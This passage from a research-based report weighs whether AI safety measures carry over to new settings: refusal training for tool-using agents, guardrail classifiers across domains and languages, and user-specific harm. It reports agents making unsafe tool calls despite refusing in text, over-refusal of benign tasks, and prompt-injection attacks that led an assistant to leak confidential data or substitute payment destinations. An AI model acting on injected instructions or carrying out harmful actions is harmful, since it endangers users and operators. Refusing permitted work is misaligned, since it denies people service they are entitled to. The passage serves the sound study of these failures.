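Restoring the signal fixed only part of the problem in most models, which suggests that the change in the signal is not the whole explanation. In runs with tools, the researchers reset the signal to its value on the matching chat prompt. This stopped only 13–34% of the unsafe calls in four models. It stopped 90% in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. Nearly everywhere, the reset mostly led the model to call no tool rather than make a safer call. Of the calls the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. A stronger intervention could stop almost all unsafe calls, but in Mistral and Llama it also stopped 87–90% of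 the tool calls on benign requests.

The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than it affects how safely the model acts. Even that may be too strong a claim for Qwen and Gemma, where deleting the signal made the model refuse harmful chat requests more often. It's hard to say what the signal represents in those two models.

#### Tools or wording?

The chat prompts in *Behavior Beyond Text* never mentioned tools, while the matching tool prompts asked for particular tools by name. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. The models may have recognised "pull this record" as harmful more easily than "use the record tool".

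Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, come closer to separating the two. They gave 11 models harmful requests paired with images, with and without tools for inspecting the image, such as zoom. Every model's refusal rate was lower with tools, by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points. For five of the models, they also varied the surrounding instructions independently of the tools. Adding tools raised the rate of failed refusals by about 4 points whichever instructions they used, while changing the instructions changed it by at most half a point.

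So tools do have an effect of their own, at least on text. It's much smaller than 10–52%, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because Takehi and colleagues measured the net change over all requests, while Gupta and colleagues looked only at requests the model had refused in chat. Takehi and colleagues also counted harmful answers, not harmful actions, so their result concerns a different link in the chain. They suggest that a model loses track of the harmful request as tool results accumulate, which is a failure of recognition. Replacing the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image made almost no difference, so the content of the results was not the cause. Repeating the request just before the final answer made refusals more common.

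The models in *Behavior Beyond Text* are also fairly small (7 to 70 billion parameters), so the company shouldn't apply the paper's percentages to a frontier model. *Mind the GAP* does show that frontier models can refuse and act at the same time, but it used artificial tools and had no chat comparison. Together the two studies are good evidence against assuming that a refusal in chat will carry over to actions, but they give a much poorer idea of how often it will fail to in a real product.

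### Is refusal the wrong kind of measure?

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) go further and argue that training agents to refuse is a category error that better training of the same kind won't fix.

Li and Zhao say that harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it from examples. The harm in an action, however, depends on whether the user authorised it. The command delete_user(7731) is the same string whether or not the user has agreed to the deletion. They claim that the text the model reads does not show what authority the user granted, so no amount of training on that text can teach the model to respect the limits of that authority.

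Li and Zhao add that refusal is too crude. An agent that needs one folder may have to choose between a tool that opens only that folder and one that opens the whole account. The safe choice is to do the task with the first tool, but a test that records only whether the agent refused or complied scores both choices the same. Li and Zhao would instead give each agent only the access its task requires, a rule that computer security calls least privilege, and have software outside the model enforce it. In the terms used above, they want developers to rely on blocking where developers now rely on refusal training.

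In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page. On 97 benign tasks, the original models failed to take a valid first step about 3% of the time. After training with either of two common methods, they failed 47–77% of the time, even though they had not yet read any outside material that could contain an attack. On a set of difficult attacks, the same training reduced the share that Llama 3 8B refused from 83% to 37% with one method and 27% with the other.

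This shows that safety training can make an agent both less useful and less safe, but not that it must. Meta's version of one of these methods produced a model that failed the first step on only 5% of tasks and completed about as many tasks as the model it was built on, though it missed more attacks. All of these models were also small, and their defences were against injected instructions, which is a different mitigation from refusal training.

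The claim that authority is absent from the model's input is the weakest part of the argument. It's often true, but an operator can add that information by writing down who may do what. Cartagena and Teixeira added three sentences about authorisation and privacy to the system prompt, and all six models made forbidden calls less often, though some of that drop may have come from using tools less. The external software needs A as well, so somebody has to specify it, which Li and Zhao list as an open problem. Whoever specifies it can also give it to the model.

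Their conclusion seems right for a narrower class of harms, in which the request looks innocent and nothing in the model's input shows that the action is off limits. If a customer asks the assistant to pay an invoice with a fraudulent account number, the model may have no reason to refuse. But when a user openly asks for a patient's confidential record, the request itself contains the warning, and the question is whether training can make the model act on it.

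### Training that reaches the action

Nawal and colleagues tested this directly. Before any extra training, 34% of the tool calls their seven small models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal. The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests answered with plain refusals and 80 benign requests answered normally, none of which involved a tool.

In three models, this text-only training reduced tool calls on new harmful requests by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for 95–99% of benign requests. So refusal training in text can affect actions. In the other four models, the same training damaged ordinary tool use. On benign requests, two stopped calling the tool and one used it noticeably less, while another produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Each model was trained only once, so we can't tell whether the models themselves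 or chance caused the difference. The tool could also only read a page, so using it did no harm in itself.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, give the agent a special tool for refusing, which ends the task when called. With this method, called MOSAIC, a refusal replaces any further action, much as a refusal in chat replaces the harmful answer, but it can't undo anything the agent has already done. The agent can also write out a safety check before each action. During training, another model compares pairs of complete attempts at a task, including the tool calls, and rewards the safer and more appropriate one.

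Training halved Qwen2.5-7B's harm score from 0.18 to 0.09 (on a scale of 0 to 1) and raised its refusals of harmful tasks from 74% to 87%. Six repeat runs gave harm scores between 0.03 and 0.15, so a single run gives only a rough estimate. Phi-4's harm score instead rose from 0.06 to 0.09 after training, and it became more vulnerable to prompt injection, though its refusals of benign tasks fell from 43% to 19%.

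The researchers couldn't train GPT-4o or GPT-5, so they gave them only the instructions and the refusal tool. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from zero to over 90% in both models. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. GPT-5's fell only from 0.11 to 0.06 because it had done little harm even when it never refused, so the benefit was much smaller than the rise in refusals suggests. The two models also began to refuse 19% and 24% of benign tasks, respectively.

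Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They used recordings of successful tasks, recordings of the agent avoiding a hazard and finishing its task, and just 81 recordings of refusals. Including the refusals raised the share of tests in which the agent avoided harm from 13.0% to 66.3% on a benchmark of ordinary instructions in risky situations. Its success on a separate set of normal tasks fell from 53.2% to 49.7%.

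The benchmark counts a harmful task as avoided whether the agent refused it or merely failed to complete it. The agent was nearly as good at normal tasks as before, so general incompetence probably doesn't explain the improvement, but the measure can't rule out failures specific to the risky tasks. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) shows how misleading such outcomes can be. On authorised security work, a standard version of Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 0.7% of runs, and a version modified to refuse less succeeded in 14.0%. Refusals don't explain the difference, because these runs contained none, and a gap between the two versions also appeared on ordinary coding.

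Safety gains from training on agent tasks can also last. In *Beyond Task Completion*, the share of harm the agent avoided fell only from 66.3% to 64.3% after further training to complete tasks. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), 84% of the safety gains from an initial round of training remained after a later round aimed at helpfulness. The researchers had expected the later round to undo most of those gains, as helpfulness training had in earlier work on chat.

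These results are evidence that training can make agents safer. A general "agent safety" score would still be of little use to the company, because a model may refuse one type of harmful action but carry out another. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, planted malicious content in the files, emails and web pages that a personal assistant reads. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded a password or other credential and never carried out a destructive action, but attempts to extract confidential data succeeded 65% of the time. Attempts to make the assistant substitute one destination for another, the tests closest to the company's worry about payments, succeeded about a third of the time.

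## Support factors: what a guardrail needs around it

A guardrail that could stop a bad payment won't do so if nobody has connected it to the payment tool. That connection is a support factor. The argument's third premise is that the new deployment has every support factor the measure needs.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie worked out the logic of such factors in 1965, using a house fire that began with a short circuit. The short circuit burned the house down only because there was something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. Those three conditions together were enough, though a fire could have started in another way, such as from an overturned oil stove. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

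A guardrail is a condition of this kind. Suppose a user makes a harmful request. Let G mean that the guardrail is switched on, S that all its support factors are present, D that a derailer is at work, and R that the model refuses without any help. The user gets no harmful answer if

(G and S and not D) or R.

G is not enough by itself, but the package in brackets fails without it. The package is enough to prevent the answer, but it isn't necessary, because R also prevents the answer. Each support factor in S is also an INUS condition. We call the guardrail the cause and the rest its support factors only because the company is deciding whether to add the guardrail.

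### Derailers and protective conditions

Cartwright and colleagues distinguish derailers, which stop a cause from producing its effect, from detractors, which only weaken the effect. The difference is one of degree, so "derailer" can cover both. They add that one can often redescribe a derailer as a missing support factor. The choice of words matters mainly because it affects what one does next. Calling the problem a missing support factor suggests adding something, while calling it a derailer suggests looking for a protective condition to block it.

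Protective conditions aren't always available. In the case behind the sugary-drinks tax example, manufacturers found cheaper ways to make their drinks and so raised prices by less. Cartwright and colleagues doubt that anyone could have guarded against this in advance. Attackers can also derail a guardrail by studying it and adapting to it, a risk that Pham, Vu and colleagues acknowledge in *UniGuard* (2026).

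The support factors also depend on how a measure works. The tax can work by making the product a worse bargain or by reminding shoppers of the health warnings. Cartwright and colleagues list four support factors for each route, and the only one on both lists is that shoppers notice the higher price. The warnings should stress diabetes and heart trouble if the reminder works because people avoid what they think will hurt them, but feeling better and living longer if it works because people pursue what they think is good for them.

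A company could use the same classifier to block messages or to send them to human reviewers. Blocking requires software that can stop a message in time. Review requires people who understand the message's language and have time to read it, and the harm must develop slowly enough for them to prevent it. So a classifier's success at blocking chat messages doesn't show that it will work for flagging payments to reviewers.

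### What a blocking guardrail needs

Cartwright calls the hunt for a measure's support factors a horizontal search. One can carry it out for a blocking guardrail by following its steps. A classifier receives some text and gives it a score, and other software compares the score with a threshold and blocks the text if the score is too high. For this to reduce harm, at least five things must hold:

1. The text resembles the classifier's training data.
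2. The classifier can handle the language.
3. The harm is visible in the text that the classifier receives.
4. The threshold suits the traffic.
5. Something acts on the verdict.

Cartwright doesn't discuss guardrails, and some guardrails will need more than this. The first two items have attracted most of the research.

### Unfamiliar text

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on about 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

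These figures are hard to compare because the two sets contain different proportions of harmful and benign prompts. The public set had about 800 harmful prompts and 500 benign ones, while the new set had 135 harmful prompts and ten benign ones. A guardrail that let every prompt through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a fall of 31 points with no change in its behaviour.

From Young's totals one can work out roughly what share of the harmful prompts each guardrail caught:

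| Guardrail | Fall in accuracy | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

(The ranges allow for not knowing how many of the ten benign prompts each guardrail got right.) Qwen3Guard's loss is real and very large. LlamaGuard may have lost nothing, since it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian's performance also changed little, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts and misclassified a third of the benign ones. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian may be the better choice where new attacks are likely. It caught more of the new prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it would also make many more errors on a company's ordinary messages.

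The new prompts were also harder to classify. Many public prompts openly request something harmful, while Young's new ones are worded as business or research questions. Some of the labels are debatable. One of Young's examples of an attack asks how an organisation would detect and mitigate a disinformation campaign, and a guardrail isn't obviously wrong to allow it. Young thinks some guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts, but can't prove it. The fall could come from memorised prompts, unfamiliar wording or a different idea of what counts as harmful, and the test can't separate these causes.

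Robustness to one kind of change also did not predict robustness to another. When Young changed the template that presents each prompt to the guardrail, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by 1.0 point across seven templates, while ShieldGemma-2B's varied by 20.7 points. Qwen3Guard was the steadiest of the five guardrails in this test but lost the most accuracy on new prompts. This counts against Young's proposal that steadiness across templates may indicate that a guardrail will cope with new attacks.

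#### A small loss in new domains

PolicyGuard-4B, by contrast, lost little accuracy in new domains. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained it to decide whether a web agent had broken a rule, given the rule and a log of the agent's actions. One rule forbids clicking "Delete" without asking for confirmation. The logs covered five domains: a forum, a map, a code-hosting site, a shop and the shop's administration pages. The researchers trained the guardrail on four domains at a time and tested it on the fifth. Its average accuracy was 93.3% in the domains it had trained on and 90.8% in the one left out.

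The study designs explain much of the difference from Young's result. Wen and colleagues changed the website and kept nearly everything else the same. All the logs came from one agent and used one format. GPT-4o drafted the rules in every domain, and the same procedure produced the labels. The input included the rule, so the guardrail didn't have to know what the new domain prohibited. Young changed the prompts' wording and the way the prompts disguised harm, and didn't give the guardrails a rule for each case.

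PolicyGuard's later results support this explanation. Pham and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks and reported F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. It scored 0.88 on Wen and colleagues' own benchmark and 0.72 on DynaBench, which also uses written rules. It scored 0.07 on ATBench, which contains longer agent logs from another source. ATBench tests for unsafe behaviour in general, so the task changed along with the format. PolicyGuard apparently works on unfamiliar websites but needs a familiar format and task.

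#### From chat to agent logs

Chat guardrails do just as badly on agent logs. Qwen3Guard-0.6B scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on four benchmarks of user prompts, but only 0.10 on the agent logs in ATBench. The larger Qwen3Guard-4B scored 0.08 there, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.07. For a company moving a guardrail from a chatbot to an agent, this drop is more worrying than the one on unseen prompts.

Pham and colleagues then tried to supply the missing support factor by training. They took 1,000 safety cases and wrote each in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent log. Training Qwen3Guard-0.6B on these produced UniGuard-0.6B, which scored 0.66 on ATBench. Its scores on ordinary prompts and answers were almost the same as Qwen3Guard-0.6B's. Part of the training taught the model to represent different forms of the same case similarly. Without that part, the ATBench score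 was 0.43.

F1 can make such improvements look larger than they are. On Wen and colleagues' benchmark, UniGuard raised F1 from 0.04 to 0.65. But about 42% of the benchmark's cases are violations, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score about 0.60. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 in both papers, and its 42% accuracy in Wen and colleagues' paper suggests that it flagged nearly everything.

### Languages

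*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guardrails on dialogues in which a chatbot either follows or breaks a written policy. The dialogues are based on questions from doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in African countries. The tests used the dialogues in English and in translations into ten African languages, and also varied the language of the policy. The table gives the F1 scores.

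| Guardrail | All in English | African-language dialogue, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| CultureGuard | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| DynaGuard | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| PolyGuard | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
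| NeMoGuard | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

PolyGuard was the only guardrail whose score didn't drop outside English. It still did worse there than the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which lost 19 points but had scored much higher in English. A company should therefore choose a guardrail by its score in the new language, rather than by how much its score drops. The English score is a poor substitute, because the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard were almost equal in English but 26 points apart when the policy and the dialogue were both in an African language.

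Poor translation may explain some of the losses, especially in the last column. Google Translate produced the translations, and an automatic check removed those below a quality cut-off. The researchers chose the cut-off after native speakers reviewed 20 samples in each of four languages, but the other six languages had no such review.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, relied more heavily on native speakers. Three people from the relevant country labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe, and annotators corrected the machine translations. Most guardrails again did worse in the ten African languages than in English. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the others tended to flag harmless ones. Missed harmful prompts are easier to overlook, because the people harmed may not report the failure, whereas customers whose ordinary questions get blocked will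 complain.

The major companies' general-purpose models made far fewer errors than the guardrails at this task. A small guardrail could also do well with the right training. Azime and colleagues trained a model with 270 million parameters on African-language data, and it performed competitively with guardrails up to 30 times larger. The test scenarios were new to it but came from the same procedure as its training data, so it had some of the advantage that PolicyGuard had in new domains, and real users' messages could be harder.

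The company could instead translate each message into English before checking it. *AfriGuard* can't show how well this would work, because its English prompts were the originals and contain none of the errors that translating a real user's Hausa or Yoruba would introduce.

A model that writes a language badly can also appear safe in it. Azime and colleagues found many cases in which a model gave no harmful help only because its answer was garbled or incomplete. In the formula above, this weakness is another alternative to the guardrail, alongside R. If the company adopted a model that wrote the language well, that alternative would disappear, and the guardrail would have to prevent more harmful answers.

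#### The language of the policy

Some guardrails apply a policy that the operator writes, and the language of that policy can affect the verdict. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, from Mozilla.ai, describes a test with 30 questions about seeking asylum, each in English and Farsi. Three models answered them, and three guardrails scored the answers under an English policy and its Farsi translation. Glider's scores differed between the two policies by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36–53% of cases, depending on which model wrote the answer. FlowJudge's scores differed by that much in 0–3% of cases.

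FlowJudge's consistency is weak evidence that it works across languages, because it gave nearly everything a high score. The human evaluator rated the Farsi answers of Mistral Small and GPT-4o lower than their English answers, while FlowJudge, under the English policy, rated the Farsi answers higher. The test was small, with one evaluator and a single run for each of these two guardrails, but it shows how a guardrail can score consistently across languages because it detects few problems in either.

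#### Tests by government institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports a joint test by government AI institutes that found fairly small losses outside English. The test covered models' own refusals, so this finding doesn't carry over to separate guardrails. The refusal results were also uneven. When prompts tried to override the model's instructions, about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the two models.

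The exercise contains some indirect evidence about guardrails, because an AI judge decided whether each answer was acceptable, which is much the same job as checking a chatbot's outputs. Human annotators disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Often the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Models have plenty of Japanese text to learn from, so a shortage of training data probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Different people annotated each language, and their standards may also have differed.

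These results are also getting old. The institutes ran the exercise in February 2025, on Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found a later joint exercise on agents, from July 2025, and none after that.

A weakness in one mitigation can affect the measurement of another. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Llama-3.1-8B received harmful requests in English and five other languages. A small guardrail, Llama Guard 3 1B, classified the answers. It flagged unsafe answers to none of the 75 English prompts and 35 of the 375 prompts in the other languages. If it missed harmful answers in Yoruba or Bengali, the true gap between English and the other languages is larger.

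### Harm that the text doesn't show

A classifier can also fail on familiar text in a familiar language if the harm depends on facts outside the text. In one example from the Mozilla.ai test, a chatbot advises a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy. This is ordinary advice for most travellers, but it could expose an asylum seeker to arrest or deportation. A policy that mentions this danger would help the guardrail catch such advice.

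Other facts are harder to put into a policy. When a user asked how long they had to appeal a rejected asylum claim in Italy, the models gave inconsistent answers of around 15 and 30 days. The guardrails couldn't look up the law but judged the answers anyway, and FlowJudge rated one fully compliant. A payment guardrail has the same problem with a fraudulent account number, which it can't tell from a legitimate one unless it can check a record.

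The harm may also become visible too late for a guardrail to prevent it. To stop a payment, for example, a guardrail must decide before the agent's log is complete. PolicyGuard's accuracy was 90.1% when it saw a complete log, but averaged 85.3% when it had to predict a violation from only the first one to five actions.

### Thresholds and traffic

A threshold that works well in a test can produce mostly false alarms in use. In Young's test, where about two thirds of the prompts were harmful, Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the benign ones. Suppose it performed equally well in a deployment where only 1% of messages are harmful. Out of 10,000 messages, it would catch 82 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag about 870 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. The company might raise the threshold to stop the complaints, and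 the guardrail would then catch fewer harmful messages than it did in the test. (Predicting a mitigation's overall effect under a new mix of traffic takes a further calculation.)

Raising the threshold sensibly requires confidence scores that match how often the guardrail is right. Pham and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by the guardrail's stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of verdicts that were correct. For Qwen3Guard-0.6B, the gap was 2 to 9 points on ordinary prompts and answers, and 49 points on ATBench. A company that set its threshold on chat messages therefore has little reason to keep it for agent logs.

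UniGuard's training reduced the gap on ATBench to 8 points. A smaller gap matters most when a company lets the guardrail decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. UniGuard could decide 73% of the ATBench cases with the part of its training aimed at calibration but only 34% without it, which would leave reviewers with about two and a half times as many cases.

### Acting on the verdict

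Sometimes a guardrail doesn't return a verdict. In Young's test, Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. One of the two wrote a fake news article on request. Young regards this as especially dangerous because the guardrail itself produces harmful content. In most products, though, users would never see that text. The more likely danger is that the surrounding software lets the message through when it finds no verdict. A simple protection is to block any message for which the guardrail returns no readable verdict, though this causes some extra false alarms.

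Even a guardrail that gives clear verdicts may help less than its accuracy suggests. Wen and colleagues put PolicyGuard between an agent and the websites it was using. The guardrail blocked 72% of the actions that broke a rule, and the agent tried again after each block. Yet the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking any rule rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%. Those percentages match 5 and 8 tasks out of 49, so the improvement may be only three tasks.

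There are two good reasons to expect a modest rise. If an agent proposes three forbidden actions during a task and the guardrail has an independent 72% chance of stopping each, it will stop all three only 37% of the time. An agent that has had an action blocked must also find a permitted way to finish the task, which the guardrail can't do for it. However, the measure may understate the reduction in harm, because it counts a task as a failure even when the guardrail blocked every forbidden action and the agent then gave up. A company worried about fraudulent payments would consider that outcome a success, though a customer waiting for a refund probably wouldn't.

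## Level of description: different users, different harms

Blocking a payment may prevent fraud or withhold a refund, so whether a guardrail worked can depend on how one describes its action. The description also affects whether a result holds in another deployment. "This guardrail blocks messages containing these English phrases" is useless in a Spanish product, while "this guardrail blocks messages that its classifier labels as harmful" might be true in both the English and Spanish products.

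Cartwright calls the search for a suitable description "vertical search" because it moves up and down between concrete and abstract descriptions of the same thing. It aims to find a level at which one causal principle holds in both settings. Cartwright's simplest example comes from geometry. A body that moves freely on a sphere follows a great circle, such as the equator, but on a flat surface it doesn't. The more abstract principle that the body follows the shortest path is true on both surfaces.

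### Teaching mothers in Bangladesh

In 1995 the World Bank began a programme to reduce malnutrition among infants in Bangladesh. The Bank took the design from a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and made little effort to adapt it, according to *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012).

White (2009) describes the programme in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*. Each week, a village woman trained for the job weighed the infants and plotted their weight against their age. If a child was badly underweight or growing too slowly, the programme provided extra food and gave the mother advice on nutrition. It did the same for pregnant women. The Bank expected most of the benefit to come from the advice, because it blamed malnutrition on ignorance more than on poverty. Even the richest fifth of families had malnourished children, and some women believed they should eat less during pregnancy.

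The programme's own records showed malnutrition falling sharply, and the Bank decided to expand it before anyone had evaluated it. But malnutrition was falling nationwide, as incomes and rice yields rose and rice became cheaper. When evaluators compared children in the programme with similar children from a national survey, they found no significant effect on average, although the most malnourished children did benefit.

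The advice reached the mothers. About 90% of those eligible brought their children, and the women who took part knew more about nutrition afterwards. But many couldn't use what they had learned. In rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and a woman who lives with her mother-in-law usually has to defer to her in the home. White reports that one group of women said they might follow the advice, but only after their mothers-in-law had died. White and Masset (2007) also found that women lacked the money and time to follow the advice. The extra food didn't always help either, since some families gave it to the child in place of a normal meal or passed it to someone else.

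Cartwright uses the case to compare three principles, each more abstract than the one before:

1. A child's nutrition improves if the mother learns more about nutrition and the family gets extra food.
2. It improves if the mother learns more and has enough resources to use what she learns.
3. It improves if the people who learn more have enough resources, control what food the household buys and who eats it, and put the child's interests first when they do so.

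The first principle was false in Bangladesh. The third could have been true in both places, but it supports the programme only where mothers fit its description, and in many Bangladeshi households they didn't.

The extra food is a support factor, the kind of thing a horizontal search looks for, and "enough resources" describes it more abstractly. The two searches can therefore be combined. Rol (2020) rejects fellow philosopher Ivarola's suggestion that looking for support factors means moving to less abstract descriptions.

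The case is messier than Cartwright's three principles make it look. White points out that nobody had rigorously tested the Tamil Nadu project, so the measure may not have worked as well there as the Bank believed. The Bangladesh programme also had problems that would have weakened it even if mothers had controlled the food. Most of the village workers could not tell from a growth chart which children to admit, so resources went to children who were unlikely to benefit.

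Later evidence gives the third principle some support. *Engagement of Husbands in a Maternal Nutrition Program* (Nguyen, Frongillo and colleagues, 2018) evaluated a programme in 20 Bangladeshi subdistricts, half of them chosen at random to receive extra nutrition services. Health workers in those areas also advised husbands, who could attend meetings about their role in buying food. The husbands' knowledge, confidence and support explained nearly half of the programme's effect on how many supplements pregnant women took, and a quarter of its effect on the variety of their diet. These shares are uncertain because the programme delivered all its services together, so the trial couldn't isolate the effect of involving husbands, and the analysis relied on statistical associations in the final survey.

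Control over food can also change. *The roles of community nutrition scholars in changing mothers' child feeding* reports on interviews and group discussions about a project that trained 5,000 mothers in southern Bangladesh. After the training, many of the women could persuade their husbands to buy nutritious food, which they couldn't do before. Teaching mothers may sometimes give them the control that the third principle requires.

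White thought the evaluation clearly showed that the remedy was to include husbands and mothers-in-law in the counselling, choose the children more carefully and train the workers better. The Bank reused the old design in the national programme, which was in trouble three years later and closed early.

### How abstract should a principle be?

More abstract principles are not always better. Cartwright considers a British policy of pressing fathers to attend parenting classes to improve their children's welfare. "Father" may be too abstract, because it includes men who neither live with the child nor look after it. "Making a male carer attend classes" may still be too concrete, because it could mean informing him, which should help the child, or humiliating him in public, which could harm the child. If it does both, in proportions that vary between communities, no principle about classes is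 reliable.

The same mitigation can protect some users and harm others. For example, a rule that ends any conversation on a dangerous subject protects ordinary users but harms users in crisis.

Cartwright advises committing to no more than one needs. Each step up in abstraction implies predictions about more places that nobody has examined.

Abstraction also makes measurement harder. To compare schools, officials want to use the same procedure everywhere, such as counting exam passes at grade C or better. These counts are easy to compare but may miss much of what a school does for its pupils. The economist Amartya Sen has proposed measuring how many lives worth living are open to a person. This measure should apply to everyone, but it gives little idea of what to count.

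A definition that works in one case can fail when one learns more about that case. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire used to tell audiences about interrogating a young French fascist whom the Free French were going to execute. He asked whether it would be right to falsely promise the prisoner his life in exchange for information. Each audience largely agreed on an answer, but the answer depended on how much detail Hampshire included.

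"Give a safe answer" has the same problems. Safe answers probably lead to less harm than unsafe ones in every deployment, but a developer can't tell from this which answers are safe, and one more fact about the user can change whether an answer is safe.

### The same answer for different users

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much facts about the user matter. They used Reddit posts to write 48 questions about health and personal finance, such as how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, which contained nothing about the person asking.

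People with experience in health care or financial advice then wrote profiles of invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 facts, including age, income, debts, health and family situation. Another model, o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, where 3 means "somewhat unsafe" and 5 means "safe". It rated each answer first for a generic user and then for particular users whose profiles it could see.

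| Answers from | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, finance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

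One of the highly vulnerable users was a 17-year-old who had recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia. A model answered the question about losing weight by recommending eating less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every fortnight. This is ordinary advice for most people, but it could trigger a relapse in someone recovering from an eating disorder. The model suggested that people with a history of disordered eating consult a professional, but only in the last line.

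Another example is less convincing. A single parent with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the model advised putting the money into savings, where it would earn much less than the debt costs. But the model suggested this only while the user decided what to do, and the next step it recommended was paying off high-interest debt, including credit cards. Many financial advisers would probably consider that answer fairly safe.

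Nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts. Its instructions allowed it to take off a point for highly vulnerable users and add a point for users with strong resources. Scores for highly vulnerable users were 1.8 to 2.2 points below the generic scores, so even if o3 had taken off the point every time, a gap of about 0.8 to 1.2 points would remain. But scores for users with low vulnerability were all less than a point above the generic scores, so the instruction alone could account for that difference.

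Adding the missing facts to users' questions reduced the problem considerably but did not remove it. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. With five facts, the average gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable users fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance. In health, it fell from 2.1–2.2 to 1.3–1.4 for Claude and Gemini.

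The researchers had also asked regular users of language models which facts they would be most likely to mention. The users' top five were almost the same as the five that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. This is encouraging, but users may not actually mention the facts they say they would.

### What users have to do

An experiment with real conversations gives less reason for optimism. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having these problems. Participants chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use. Most of the control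 group used search engines or trusted websites.

The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions, but only 66–73% of the time in conversation with participants. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers, which was worse than the control group. They chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group, while the models alone chose it 56.3% of the time.

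The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may exaggerate how much was lost. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The question of what to do allowed only one answer, and the gap there was much smaller, a little over 12 points.

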